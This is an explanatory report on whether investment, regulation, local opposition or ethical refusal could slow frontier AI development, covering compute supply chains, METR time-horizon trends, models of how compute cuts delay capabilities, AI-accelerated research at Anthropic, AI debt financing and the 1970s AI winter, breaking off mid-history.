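# Can economic, political or ethical constraints halt AI progress?

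## What frontier AI development depends on and what would count as stopping it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors. A few companies do most of that work, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. Their models write software, answer expert questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, and they have improved quickly. It is an open question whether anything other than a technical dead end could stop that improvement. Investors could lose confidence, towns could refuse data centers, legislatures could forbid the work, and researchers or whole companies could decline to do it on ethical grounds. In what follows, a *brake* is any economic, political or ethical factor that slows frontier AI development.

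People disagree about how much constraints can slow AI partly because they disagree about how it would develop without them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from more than 100 experts, treats several courses to 2030 as plausible. Progress could slow or level off for lack of data or energy, continue at its current rate, or speed up dramatically if AI systems begin to accelerate AI research. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks this acceleration has already begun. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI automating the research that produces better AI.) Unlike people who simply call AI inevitable, he allows that the companies could choose to stop, or that others could stop them.

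A good part of the dispute is over what "stopping AI" means. Someone who says nobody can stop it and someone who says it would be easy could both be right. The first may mean that businesses will go on using the models they already have, while the second may be thinking of the next training run, which needs a great deal of electricity and a building permit.

### The inputs and who supplies them

To build a frontier model, a developer collects an enormous amount of text, code and images and feeds it to a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Tens of thousands of chips work for weeks or months to adjust those numbers until the network predicts the data well. The developer then refines the model for particular kinds of work, a stage called post-training. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training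 process strengthens whatever led to good answers. The same kinds of chips then run the finished model for customers. The computing power used in all these stages is usually called *compute*.

Chips have the fewest suppliers. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the processors that developers use, and Google designs its own. Both rely mainly on TSMC, in Taiwan, to manufacture them. TSMC relies on ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of the fast memory beside each processor. Huawei leads a separate Chinese supply chain, which lacks access to ASML's best machines. A war or an export ban affecting one of these points in the supply chain would affect almost every developer outside China at once, and replacing a chip factory takes years.

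Frontier AI development also depends on electricity and sites for data centers. The largest AI data centers draw about a gigawatt (GW), or one billion watts, which is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Each one needs land, a grid connection, transformers, cooling equipment and sometimes a private gas plant. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle build many of these centers and rent space in them to other developers. Local utilities, county boards and state regulators can each block a site, but the builder can then try another county.

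Frontier AI development depends on capital to pay for all its other inputs. Bengio and colleagues report that developers have announced data-center investments worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Google and Meta can cover much of their share from advertising profits, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have depended far more on outside investors.

Researchers with the right experience are scarce because few companies have ever owned enough chips for anyone to learn how to run a training job of this size. When these researchers change employers, they take what they know with them. For data, developers began with text from the public web, which cost them little unless a publisher or a court objected. They now also pay specialists to write difficult problems, and they build practice tasks with answers a computer can check.

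Unlike the other things frontier development depends on, legal permission is mostly there by default. American companies have not needed a license to train their frontier models. They do need permits for buildings and power plants, export licenses to sell certain chips abroad, and a defensible right to their data. A government can withdraw permission far faster than anyone can build a chip factory, so the law is potentially the quickest constraint to impose and the one that depends most on political will.

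These inputs reinforce one another. A better model attracts customers and investors, whose money buys chips and power. The chips let researchers run more experiments and train a larger model, and they help attract good researchers. A new data center brings tax revenue, which gives officials a reason to approve another. The loop can also run in reverse, because a disappointing model makes it harder to raise money for more chips.

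AI models are now an input to AI development too. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied internal data at Anthropic to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. By Mowshowitz's account of the findings, capabilities there were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check this closely. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers. If the estimate is about right, losing some human researchers would slow a developer less than it once did, because models can replace part of their work. But those models run on chips,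 so a chip shortage now also reduces the supply of research labor.

### Capability, use and effects

"AI progress" can refer to rising capability at the frontier, to wider use of existing models, or to the effects of that use on society, such as new medicines and lost jobs. A constraint can affect one of these without affecting the others. In the spring of 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks. The withdrawal stopped ordinary use in Italy, but the order didn't require OpenAI to stop training any models.

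AI use varies widely from place to place, even where nobody forbids it, although the frontier is the same everywhere. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues counted at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems. They put adoption above half the population in some countries and probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that how fast society changes will depend more on the speed of human and organizational change than on capability. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but a new drug still has to pass through clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and safety risks. A model that proposed ten times as many promising molecules would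 leave most of that delay in place. The researchers don't regard the delay as fixed, and want to know how regulators could test drugs faster. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued similarly in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that in fields where mistakes can kill, use lags decades behind innovation.

None of this slows frontier development itself. Kapoor and colleagues observe that many AI executives expect superintelligence to overcome such bottlenecks, and that some of the industry's strongest critics assume the same and therefore focus on slowing capability. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object when the goal becomes preserving the status quo. They cite resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

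Their argument applies better to hospitals than to AI laboratories. A hospital needs regulators, insurers and doctors to agree before it changes how it treats patients, but a laboratory can give its own researchers a new model as soon as the model works. So if AI does speed up AI research, slow institutions elsewhere will do little to hold capability back. Kapoor and colleagues take this possibility seriously and have begun to test it. In their first trials, expert reviewers rejected the papers that frontier AI agents produced, and the team sees a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. The team plans to repeat the trials as models improve.

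Limits on the use of AI can affect frontier development in one way, by reducing developers' funding. If hospitals, banks and law firms buy less AI than investors expected, developers will eventually have less to spend on chips, though a developer with patient backers may hardly notice.

### The present pace

The best-known measure of AI's speed is the *time horizon*. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the working time of a human expert, at which a model should succeed half the time. METR times people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then sets models to work on the same tasks. It fits a curve to the results. In its simplest form the curve is

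p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon and b says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. For an 80% chance the task has to be shorter, often much shorter.

In March 2025, Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their METR colleagues put the horizon of the best models at around 50 minutes and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, had put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, with public models reaching up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. The increase amounts to about five doublings in twenty months, though the comparison is rough because the tasks changed.

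The growth rate of METR's time horizons looks more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a forum writer under the name ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which the reanalysis didn't test. Nor does each doubling represent an equal increase in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, William Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. The tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the one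 from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models are now past the easier range, so their recent doublings are harder to dismiss than some of the early ones.

A more serious doubt is whether these results apply to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Ramez Naam, 2026) compares time horizons projected from benchmark scores with figures OpenAI and Google have published for real tasks inside the two companies. At 80% success, the projections were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations had predicted. Naam had little or no comparable data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration. METR's own newer tests point to a similar weakness. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) relays an MIT Technology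 Review account in which models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff judged none of them useful, though the best recent models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. The 27-hour figure therefore applies to well-specified tasks with checkable answers, and doesn't mean that a model can do three days of any employee's work.

Training compute is a second measure of the pace of progress, based on inputs. Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán of the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used in frontier training runs had grown four to five times a year since 2010, or doubled every five to six months. Bengio and colleagues found in 2026 that developers were still training larger models and getting better ones. They add that a growing share of the improvement comes from post-training and from letting a model compute for longer before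 it answers, so the size of the initial training run accounts for less of the improvement than it once did.

### Slowdown, pause and halt

A *slowdown* is a lower rate of progress. A *pause* is a stop with a planned end, and a *halt* is a stop with no planned end. A *moratorium* is a formal suspension, usually for a stated period or until certain conditions hold.

When growth is exponential, even a large slowdown can still fall far short of a halt. With a doubling every 3.6 months, the time horizon grows about tenfold in a year. If a law or market crash restored the older rate of one doubling every seven months, it would roughly halve the speed of progress. That would be a remarkably large effect, yet the horizon would still more than triple in a year, from 27 hours to nearly 90. A complete six-month pause would forgo about the same threefold gain at today's rate, provided that developers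 didn't catch up afterwards using chips and ideas they had saved up during the pause.

Four measures help in comparing brakes. *Size* is how much of an input the brake removes. Losing a third of next year's new chips would be a large cut to supply, but installed chips would keep running. *Coverage* is how many developers the brake binds. If Anthropic alone stopped training, OpenAI and Google could carry on. *Duration* is how long the brake lasts, which was about four weeks for the Italian order. *Leakage* is how much activity escapes the brake, as when a company that can't buy certain chips rents them in another country.

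If a rule halved for two years the training compute of developers who hold 60% of the world's total, and a fifth of the forbidden training continued secretly, the world's training compute would fall by 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 24%. But the leading developer sets the frontier, so if the rule doesn't cover that developer, the frontier may not slow at all. If a stricter rule stopped the leader completely and the nearest developer outside the rule were six months behind, the leader's model would remain the world's best for about six months. It might remain so somewhat longer, because followers catch up partly by copying, and this one would have less left to copy as it closed the gap.

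## How much a cut in computing power slows AI capabilities

Most constraints on frontier AI would work by reducing compute. If investment falls, developers can buy fewer chips, and if they are refused a building permit for a data center, they have nowhere to run the chips. How much either would slow progress depends on how much of that progress comes from adding compute every year and how much comes from better methods, which researchers might keep finding with the chips they already have.

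Developers improve models by using compute for training and for experiments. In experiments, researchers test ideas on smaller models and keep the few that work, so that the next large model gets more out of each chip. Experiments seem to use most of the compute. In one calculation in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that training uses only a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute. A chip shortage therefore reduces both the size of a training run and the number of ideas researchers can test for later models.

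### From compute to the time horizon

Whitfill and colleagues wanted to forecast METR's time horizon in a world where developers can no longer expand their compute as fast as before. Their model has four main quantities. Y is the 50% time horizon, C is training compute and E is experimental compute. A is algorithmic efficiency: when A doubles, a developer gets from one chip the training that used to take two. The product A × C is *effective compute*, and in the first equation the time horizon depends on nothing else:

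Y = F(A × C)

F can be almost any smooth function at this stage. The second equation, which comes from the economics of innovation, describes how quickly algorithms improve:

dA/dt = k × A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here t is time, dA/dt is the rate at which A rises, and k is a constant. The positive exponent λ measures how much extra experiments help, and the positive exponent β measures how fast new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

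Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, k × E^λ / A^β. This rate is constant only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, which happens when A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that, at compute's current growth rate, any gap between A's growth rate and this steady rate halves within months.

The last step uses history. From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon and compute both grew at nearly constant rates. In this model that can happen only if F is a power law, meaning that a 1% rise in effective compute always lifts the horizon by the same percentage, γ, however capable the model already is. If training and experimental compute both grow at a rate g, then

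growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

and everything on the right except g is a constant. When compute growth halves, growth in the time horizon halves too.

Compute has been multiplying four to five times a year, and at half that growth rate it would still slightly more than double every year. Suppose instead that a developer lost half its chips in a fire and then returned to its old rate of growth. This would set its compute back five or six months, and the model implies that its capabilities would end up trailing by about as much. They would trail by less at first, because the developer would keep the algorithms it had already found. A lower growth rate, in contrast, puts the developer further behind every month, so a constraint that lasts for years can delay capabilities more than a sudden, large loss.

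The equations can also model a rule that limits only large training runs. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, which makes growth in training compute and growth in experiment compute almost equally important. Slowing only the growth of training compute would then have about half the effect of slowing both. If all compute stopped growing, progress would gradually slow rather than stop on a particular date, because when E is constant, A still rises in the second equation, but by a smaller percentage each year.

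To test the power law, Whitfill and colleagues compared models trained with similar algorithms but different amounts of compute. They used Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which each came in several sizes trained in much the same way. If F is a power law, plotting the horizon against compute on logarithmic axes should give straight lines with the same slope for both families. The researchers inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores. For Llama, they also ran METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

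A single slope fitted the 30 data points with a shared-slope R² of 0.906, meaning that once each combination of model family and benchmark had its own starting level, training compute accounted for about 91% of the remaining variation. The points leveled off at the top, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the ratio of data to model size fell as the models got bigger. Developers of the models in METR's sample probably kept that ratio closer to constant. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the amount an ideally balanced run would have needed to predict text equally well, which raised the R² to 0.949. They estimated γ at about 0.45, so ten times the training compute with unchanged algorithms would lengthen the horizon 2.8 times.

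The fit is good over about four orders of magnitude, but it comes from only two families, and Whitfill and colleagues don't regard it as decisive. Both families also date from 2024, before developers relied so heavily on reinforcement learning, so γ could be different for today's models.

### From slower growth to a delay

For a realistic case, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's forecast of its compute spending to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that the price of chips for a given performance would keep falling at the 2018–2025 rate. OpenAI's compute would then grow about as fast as before until roughly 2028 and more slowly afterwards. With this slowdown, models would reach one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

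The delay is longer at the 80% standard because models reach any given task length later, so more of the remaining progress has to be made during the slowdown. Longer tasks are delayed more for the same reason. If the leveling-off in the Llama and Qwen data is real, and each further increase in compute brings a smaller gain, the delays are longer still, and models reach one-week tasks seven years late instead of two.

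Public models have reached a time horizon of 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. Reaching a working month, about 167 hours, would take about 2.6 more doublings (167/27 ≈ 6.2 ≈ 2^2.6), or about 9.5 months at 3.6 months per doubling. If compute growth halved now and growth in the time horizon immediately halved too, each doubling would take 7.2 months and reaching a working month would take about 19 months, a delay of about 9.5 months.

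More generally, if the pace falls to a fraction s of the original, a wait of T becomes T/s. Losing a quarter of compute growth would add only about three months to the 9.5-month wait, while losing nine-tenths would add about seven years. These figures only extend a trend and don't predict when models will do a month's work.

The illustration also shows a weakness in the 2025 projection. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would pass 167 hours around September 2027, before the slowdown in OpenAI's plan was due to begin, so a shortage of compute in 2028 couldn't delay it.

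### When AI speeds up its own research

In their main model, Whitfill and colleagues assume that only compute limits the discovery of new algorithms, so extra researchers, human or artificial, make no difference. This assumption excludes what they call a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms at an ever faster rate without needing more chips. In an appendix they add human researchers. With OpenAI's staff growing by a factor of 1.6 a year, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. A company can't hire people ten times faster than it did last year, but it might well get ten times as much research work out of its models.

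The most direct evidence comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, for which a small team spent eleven weeks at the company and interviewed about 15 staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's public figures come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures general capability from benchmark scores. Since October 2025, this index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

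Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration in AI progress. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. People still direct the work, and according to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own.

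This result came sooner than many specialists had expected. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a survey in which experts gave a median 20% chance to a threefold acceleration by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave it 8%. Anthropic's doubling falls short of threefold, but it took about a year. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

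In Whitfill and colleagues' model, compute alone could explain the fall in the time horizon's doubling time from 7 months to 3.6 only if compute growth sped up in proportion. Total R&D compute would have to go from growing four- or fivefold a year to growing roughly 15- to 23-fold. METR's finding about training compute makes that unlikely at Anthropic, though METR's horizon trend also covers other developers.

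However, training is only one of the two routes, and METR's statement doesn't cover the compute used for experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli 2026) makes this omission its main objection to the 80% figure. When AI helps a researcher write code faster, the researcher has more ideas ready to test, and the company has a strong reason to give those tests more chips. One Anthropic employee said the staff were "no longer bottlenecked on code" and were now limited by ideas and compute. Anthropic could probably afford the chips, since Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that its revenue is growing about tenfold a year.

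Tadepalli borrows a formula from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

(research labor)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

If AI multiplies labor by some factor and the company multiplies its R&D compute by the same factor, labor accounts for 55% of the resulting acceleration and compute for 45%. Applying this split to METR's figure of 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI labor and 36% to extra compute, with 20% unexplained. Tadepalli concludes that the evidence favors regulation that restricts R&D compute, because those limits would also remove part of the gain from AI labor.

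The weakness of this argument is that Tadepalli infers what Anthropic would have wanted to buy instead of observing what it bought. A company that needs chips quickly also has to pay more for them or take them from the stock that serves customers. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share would return to 80% if the cost of additional compute rose about two and a half times with each doubling. That is a steep rise, but a company competing for scarce chips might face something like it.

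Some of the speed-up may have nothing to do with AI researchers. Epoch AI finds that capabilities accelerated when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Over the same few months, developers also expanded reinforcement learning and let models use more compute on each answer. Three of Epoch AI's four measures show the acceleration. The fourth, based on a test that allows only five attempts at working code and no outside tools, does not. Recent training hasn't concentrated on tasks of that kind, so the new methods may have raised scores mainly on the tasks developers applied them to. Such gains could speed up progress for a while and then run out, even if nobody interfered.

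These explanations lead to quite different delays. As a further illustration, suppose the old pace and the acceleration since then each account for half of today's pace. Suppose also that compute growth halves, which halves the old part, and that only some of the acceleration depends on compute.

| Share of the acceleration that depends on compute growth | Months to a 167-hour horizon | Delay in months |
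|---|---|---|
| All of it, as in Whitfill and colleagues' model | 19 | 9.5 |
| 36%, as Tadepalli estimates | 14 | 5 |
| None of it | 13 | 3 |

The last row probably understates the delay, because AI systems that do research also need chips to run on. Even so, halving compute growth may delay AI capabilities considerably less than Whitfill and colleagues' model implies.

### Whether software alone could drive progress

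In the table, compute still grows, but more slowly. Under a complete freeze on new chips, developers could rely only on better algorithms, and AI would have to find them fast enough to make up for the missing hardware.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must already be working. Training compute is growing no faster than before, so the whole increase in the pace of progress must come from algorithms, which must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as they did. Finding better algorithms takes experimental compute as well as labor. If the two matter equally, and experimental compute stays on its previous trend, researchers need four times the labor to make discoveries twice as fast and nine times the labor to make them three times as fast. Faster progress has also used up easy ideas sooner, so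 Cotra estimates that today's pace takes about ten times the labor. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

A more cautious estimate is based on code output. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic achieves, if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Others at METR disagree with that analysis.

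Cotra mainly worries that AI progress will compound. Better models speed up the researchers, who then produce still better models sooner, and a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But the same arithmetic shows how much compute still matters. If Cotra is right, AI had to multiply research labor about tenfold just to double the pace of progress, even while training compute was still growing at its usual rate.

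Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, asks whether the loop of AI improving AI could sustain itself with compute held fixed. Greater capability would have to produce more research labor, which would have to increase total research effort, which would have to produce greater capability. Davidson thinks the first link is much stronger than it had seemed. On the second link, Davidson argues that a doubling of pace without a compute bottleneck rules out the strongest claims that the need for experiments would quickly hold up progress. A bottleneck could still appear later. Some algorithms may also work only at a larger scale than before, so researchers with a fixed stock of chips would never find them.

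The inference about the second link depends on how much Anthropic increased the computing power it used for experiments. If the increase was large, as Tadepalli suspects, Anthropic's doubling is weak evidence about research on a fixed stock of chips.

The appendix in which Whitfill and colleagues add human labor makes it possible to estimate how strong the loop would need to be. Let α be labor's share in producing new algorithms, with experimental compute supplying the rest. The estimate they cite for OpenAI is about 0.67. Now let AI do the research, hold all compute fixed, and suppose that a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency raises the supply of AI labor by φ percent. Algorithmic progress then speeds up over time only if

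φ × α × (λ/β) > 1

With α at 0.67 and λ/β at 0.95, progress on fixed chips would continue but keep slowing unless φ exceeded about 1.6. Efficiency by itself gives a φ of roughly 1, because a model that needs half the compute lets the same chips run twice as many copies. To pass the threshold, the models would also have to become considerably better researchers with each gain in efficiency. The threshold is rough because it uses estimates for one company from before AI did much of the research. It also treats labor and compute as fairly good substitutes, and it would be higher if experiments are harder to replace than that.

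Another approach is to measure how much compute researchers needed for past innovations. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the arithmetic operations in the original paper's experiments and, where possible, recorded how powerful the hardware was. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, took 4 × 10^19 operations on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 took a negligible number of operations, usually because they were faster ways to do the same calculation and needed no full training run, although some of those needed a large number of chips to test.

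Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have fit under a cap on compute. A cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, would have allowed about half of them, and so would a cap of eight Nvidia H100 chips. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The count probably understates how much compute research needs. Papers report the experiments that worked, and Barnett could not include the failures, later full-scale tests or unpublished work inside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, E includes all of these. The list also leaves out post-training, the source of much recent improvement. It gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the transformer, so half of the innovations might have brought far more or far less than half of the gains. But researchers under a cap would waste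 less compute and look for ideas that take little compute to test, so a count based on years when compute was plentiful can overstate what they would lose.

A cap that tight would also forbid the training of any modern frontier model, regardless of its effect on research. Barnett is concerned about what happens afterwards, as better algorithms let people do more with the compute they may still use. A looser cap would restrict research more over time, because the number of operations used by innovations that needed significant compute grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, much faster than chips got cheaper. If that trend continues to 2028, the median innovation of this kind will take 10^24 operations, and the median hardware will be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow algorithmic progress, even though they are a tenth to a hundredth of what frontier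 training runs used in 2025.

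## Downturns and loss of investor money

Even without any law, investors could slow the growth of compute by declining to fund it. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, puts American spending on data centers and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, a larger share than the telecom boom of the late 1990s reached. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* cites economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh's projection that spending will total $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032. AI researchers have lost much of their funding twice before, though the field had far less of it then. Economists have also studied how recessions affect research in general.

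### Who pays for the build-out

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta do much of the spending. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts their capital spending at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. Until recently, their advertising, shopping and software businesses earned enough to cover this, but now they barely do. The four companies' combined free cash flow (the money left after running costs and capital spending) was $62 billion in the year to September, 70% less than the year before. In the third quarter, it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta.

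AI companies therefore borrow to fund part of their capital spending. In January, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) expected the scale of these needs to push companies from operating cash flow to debt, with a growing role for private credit (loans from investment funds rather than banks), in the Bank for International Settlements bulletin *Financing the AI boom*. By October, debt funded about a third of AI capital spending, according to *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects* (Mills, 2026).

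Much of this debt does not appear in the technology companies' own accounts. A developer borrows to build a data center and leases it to Microsoft or Meta, and the lender makes the loan because the tenant has promised to pay rent. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), also from the Bank for International Settlements, calls such arrangements "shadow borrowing". The Bank of England estimates that the hyperscalers (the companies with the largest data centers) have a potential exposure of just over $4 trillion, including debt and commitments of this kind, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026).

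OpenAI has no older business to fund it, so it depends on customers and investors. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reports that OpenAI's revenue grew 50% between the second and third quarters of 2026, but that it had operating losses of $13.5 billion in the third quarter.

OpenAI's growth seems to have stalled. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that annualized revenue, or recent sales extended over a year, was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before and about 20% below the company's plan. OpenAI reportedly expects to burn $45 billion of cash this year and is struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round even after lowering the target. The company replies that it is "rapidly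 growing" and that its annualized revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter. It also has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If most of that is cash, OpenAI could keep burning cash at this year's rate for nearly three years without a new investor.

Anthropic is in a much stronger position. Its free cash flow turned positive in the third quarter, and in November it raised $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, in what Landymore calls the biggest stock-market listing ever. A general fall in confidence in AI companies might therefore leave one leading developer short of money while another still has plenty.

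### From lost confidence to fewer experiments

When lenders lose confidence, they pull back first from the weakest borrowers. In AI these are mostly the *neoclouds*, companies such as CoreWeave that borrow to buy chips and then rent out the computing power. Drawing on newspaper reports, Parekh (2026) writes in *AI* that CoreWeave's data-center leases run for at least 15 years, while customers such as Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI commit for less time. If those customers leave, CoreWeave still owes the rent. In October the yield on one of its bonds rose above 15%, a sign that investors doubted they would be repaid.

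A borrower in that position has to postpone new data centers, but the effect reaches research laboratories only later. SB Energy, which SoftBank controls, has contracts worth $430 billion, mostly with OpenAI, and needs $174 billion to fulfill them. It has put its stock-market listing on hold and hasn't yet completed a data center. If SB Energy never raises the money, OpenAI will lose compute it was counting on for later years but keep every chip it uses today. It would then have to find another supplier or divide a smaller supply between its customers and its researchers. Delays from local opposition add to the strain because, as the newsletter Interconnected points out, the owner of an unfinished building has to make debt payments before the building brings in any revenue.

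The autumn of 2026 provided a partial test. Mills reports that companies worldwide issued $113 billion of AI-related debt in June but only $23 billion in September. On November 5 the Nasdaq 100, a technology-heavy index of large companies, lost $2.5 trillion in value. Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026) reports that some banks were reluctant to finance new deals even with a guarantee from Google or Anthropic. The neocloud Nebius abandoned a bond sale but got a $3.5 billion loan from Citigroup. The strongest borrowers could still raise money but paid more for it, as the extra interest on ten-year hyperscaler debt had risen by about half a percentage point since January.

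By the end of November lenders had returned. The Chinese financial site 金融界's *全球AI相关债务发行今年迄今达5990亿美元 较2025年全年翻倍有余* (2026) puts November's issuance at $80 billion and the year's total at $599 billion, compared with $226 billion in all of 2025. The worst of the credit shortage lasted a couple of months, too short to have much effect on the supply of chips. But it shows how suddenly lenders can pull back, and that they pull back from the neoclouds long before they do from Google.

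A longer funding shortage could make itself worse. Heatmap's *A Backup Plan for the AI Boom*, by the policy analyst Advait Arun, describes a scenario in which a company can't pay its lease or find a lender. It sells its chips, and the price of used chips falls. Other companies have borrowed against the same kinds of chips, so their lenders now have less security and may want their money back. Arun expects the largest technology companies to buy what is left. According to PREA Quarterly's *Where Are They Now?* (2026), Arun had become less worried by the summer about many loans falling due together, because developers had found a way to finance data centers with bonds. But the industry still had long-term debts and uncertain income.

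In Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*, Stefan Hepp estimates that in a severe case AI-linked shares would lose $10–14 trillion in value, but lenders would lose only $60–140 billion. Most of the lenders' losses would fall on private-credit funds and the pension plans and endowments behind them. These lenders rely little on short-term funding, so Hepp expects projects to be delayed and refinancings to fail over months or years, rather than a sudden run like that of 2008. If he is right, a credit squeeze would gradually slow the growth of compute, and stronger developers would have time to take over sites and chips from weaker ones.

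Installed chips would keep running through a downturn, because running them is cheap compared with buying them. An Nvidia H100, which cost around $30,000 new, draws perhaps 1.4 kilowatts including cooling. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, that is about $1,000 of electricity a year. Staff and maintenance add to the running costs, but a creditor who seizes a working data center will nearly always earn more by renting it out than by switching it off.

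### The AI winters

AI researchers know from experience what it is like to lose their backers. Historians call the two main episodes *AI winters*.

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician who didn't work in AI, to review the field. His report, published by the council in 1973, concluded that no part of AI had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. Lighthill's main technical objection was the "combinatorial explosion". A program that plans by searching through possible actions can manage a few toy blocks on a table, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of objects, so the same method fails in a factory. The council withdrew support from most AI research, which continued at a handful of universities, including Edinburgh. Large sums returned only in 1983, when the Alvey Programme provided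 £350 million over five years for advanced computing, of which AI was only one part. About £150 million of that came from industry.

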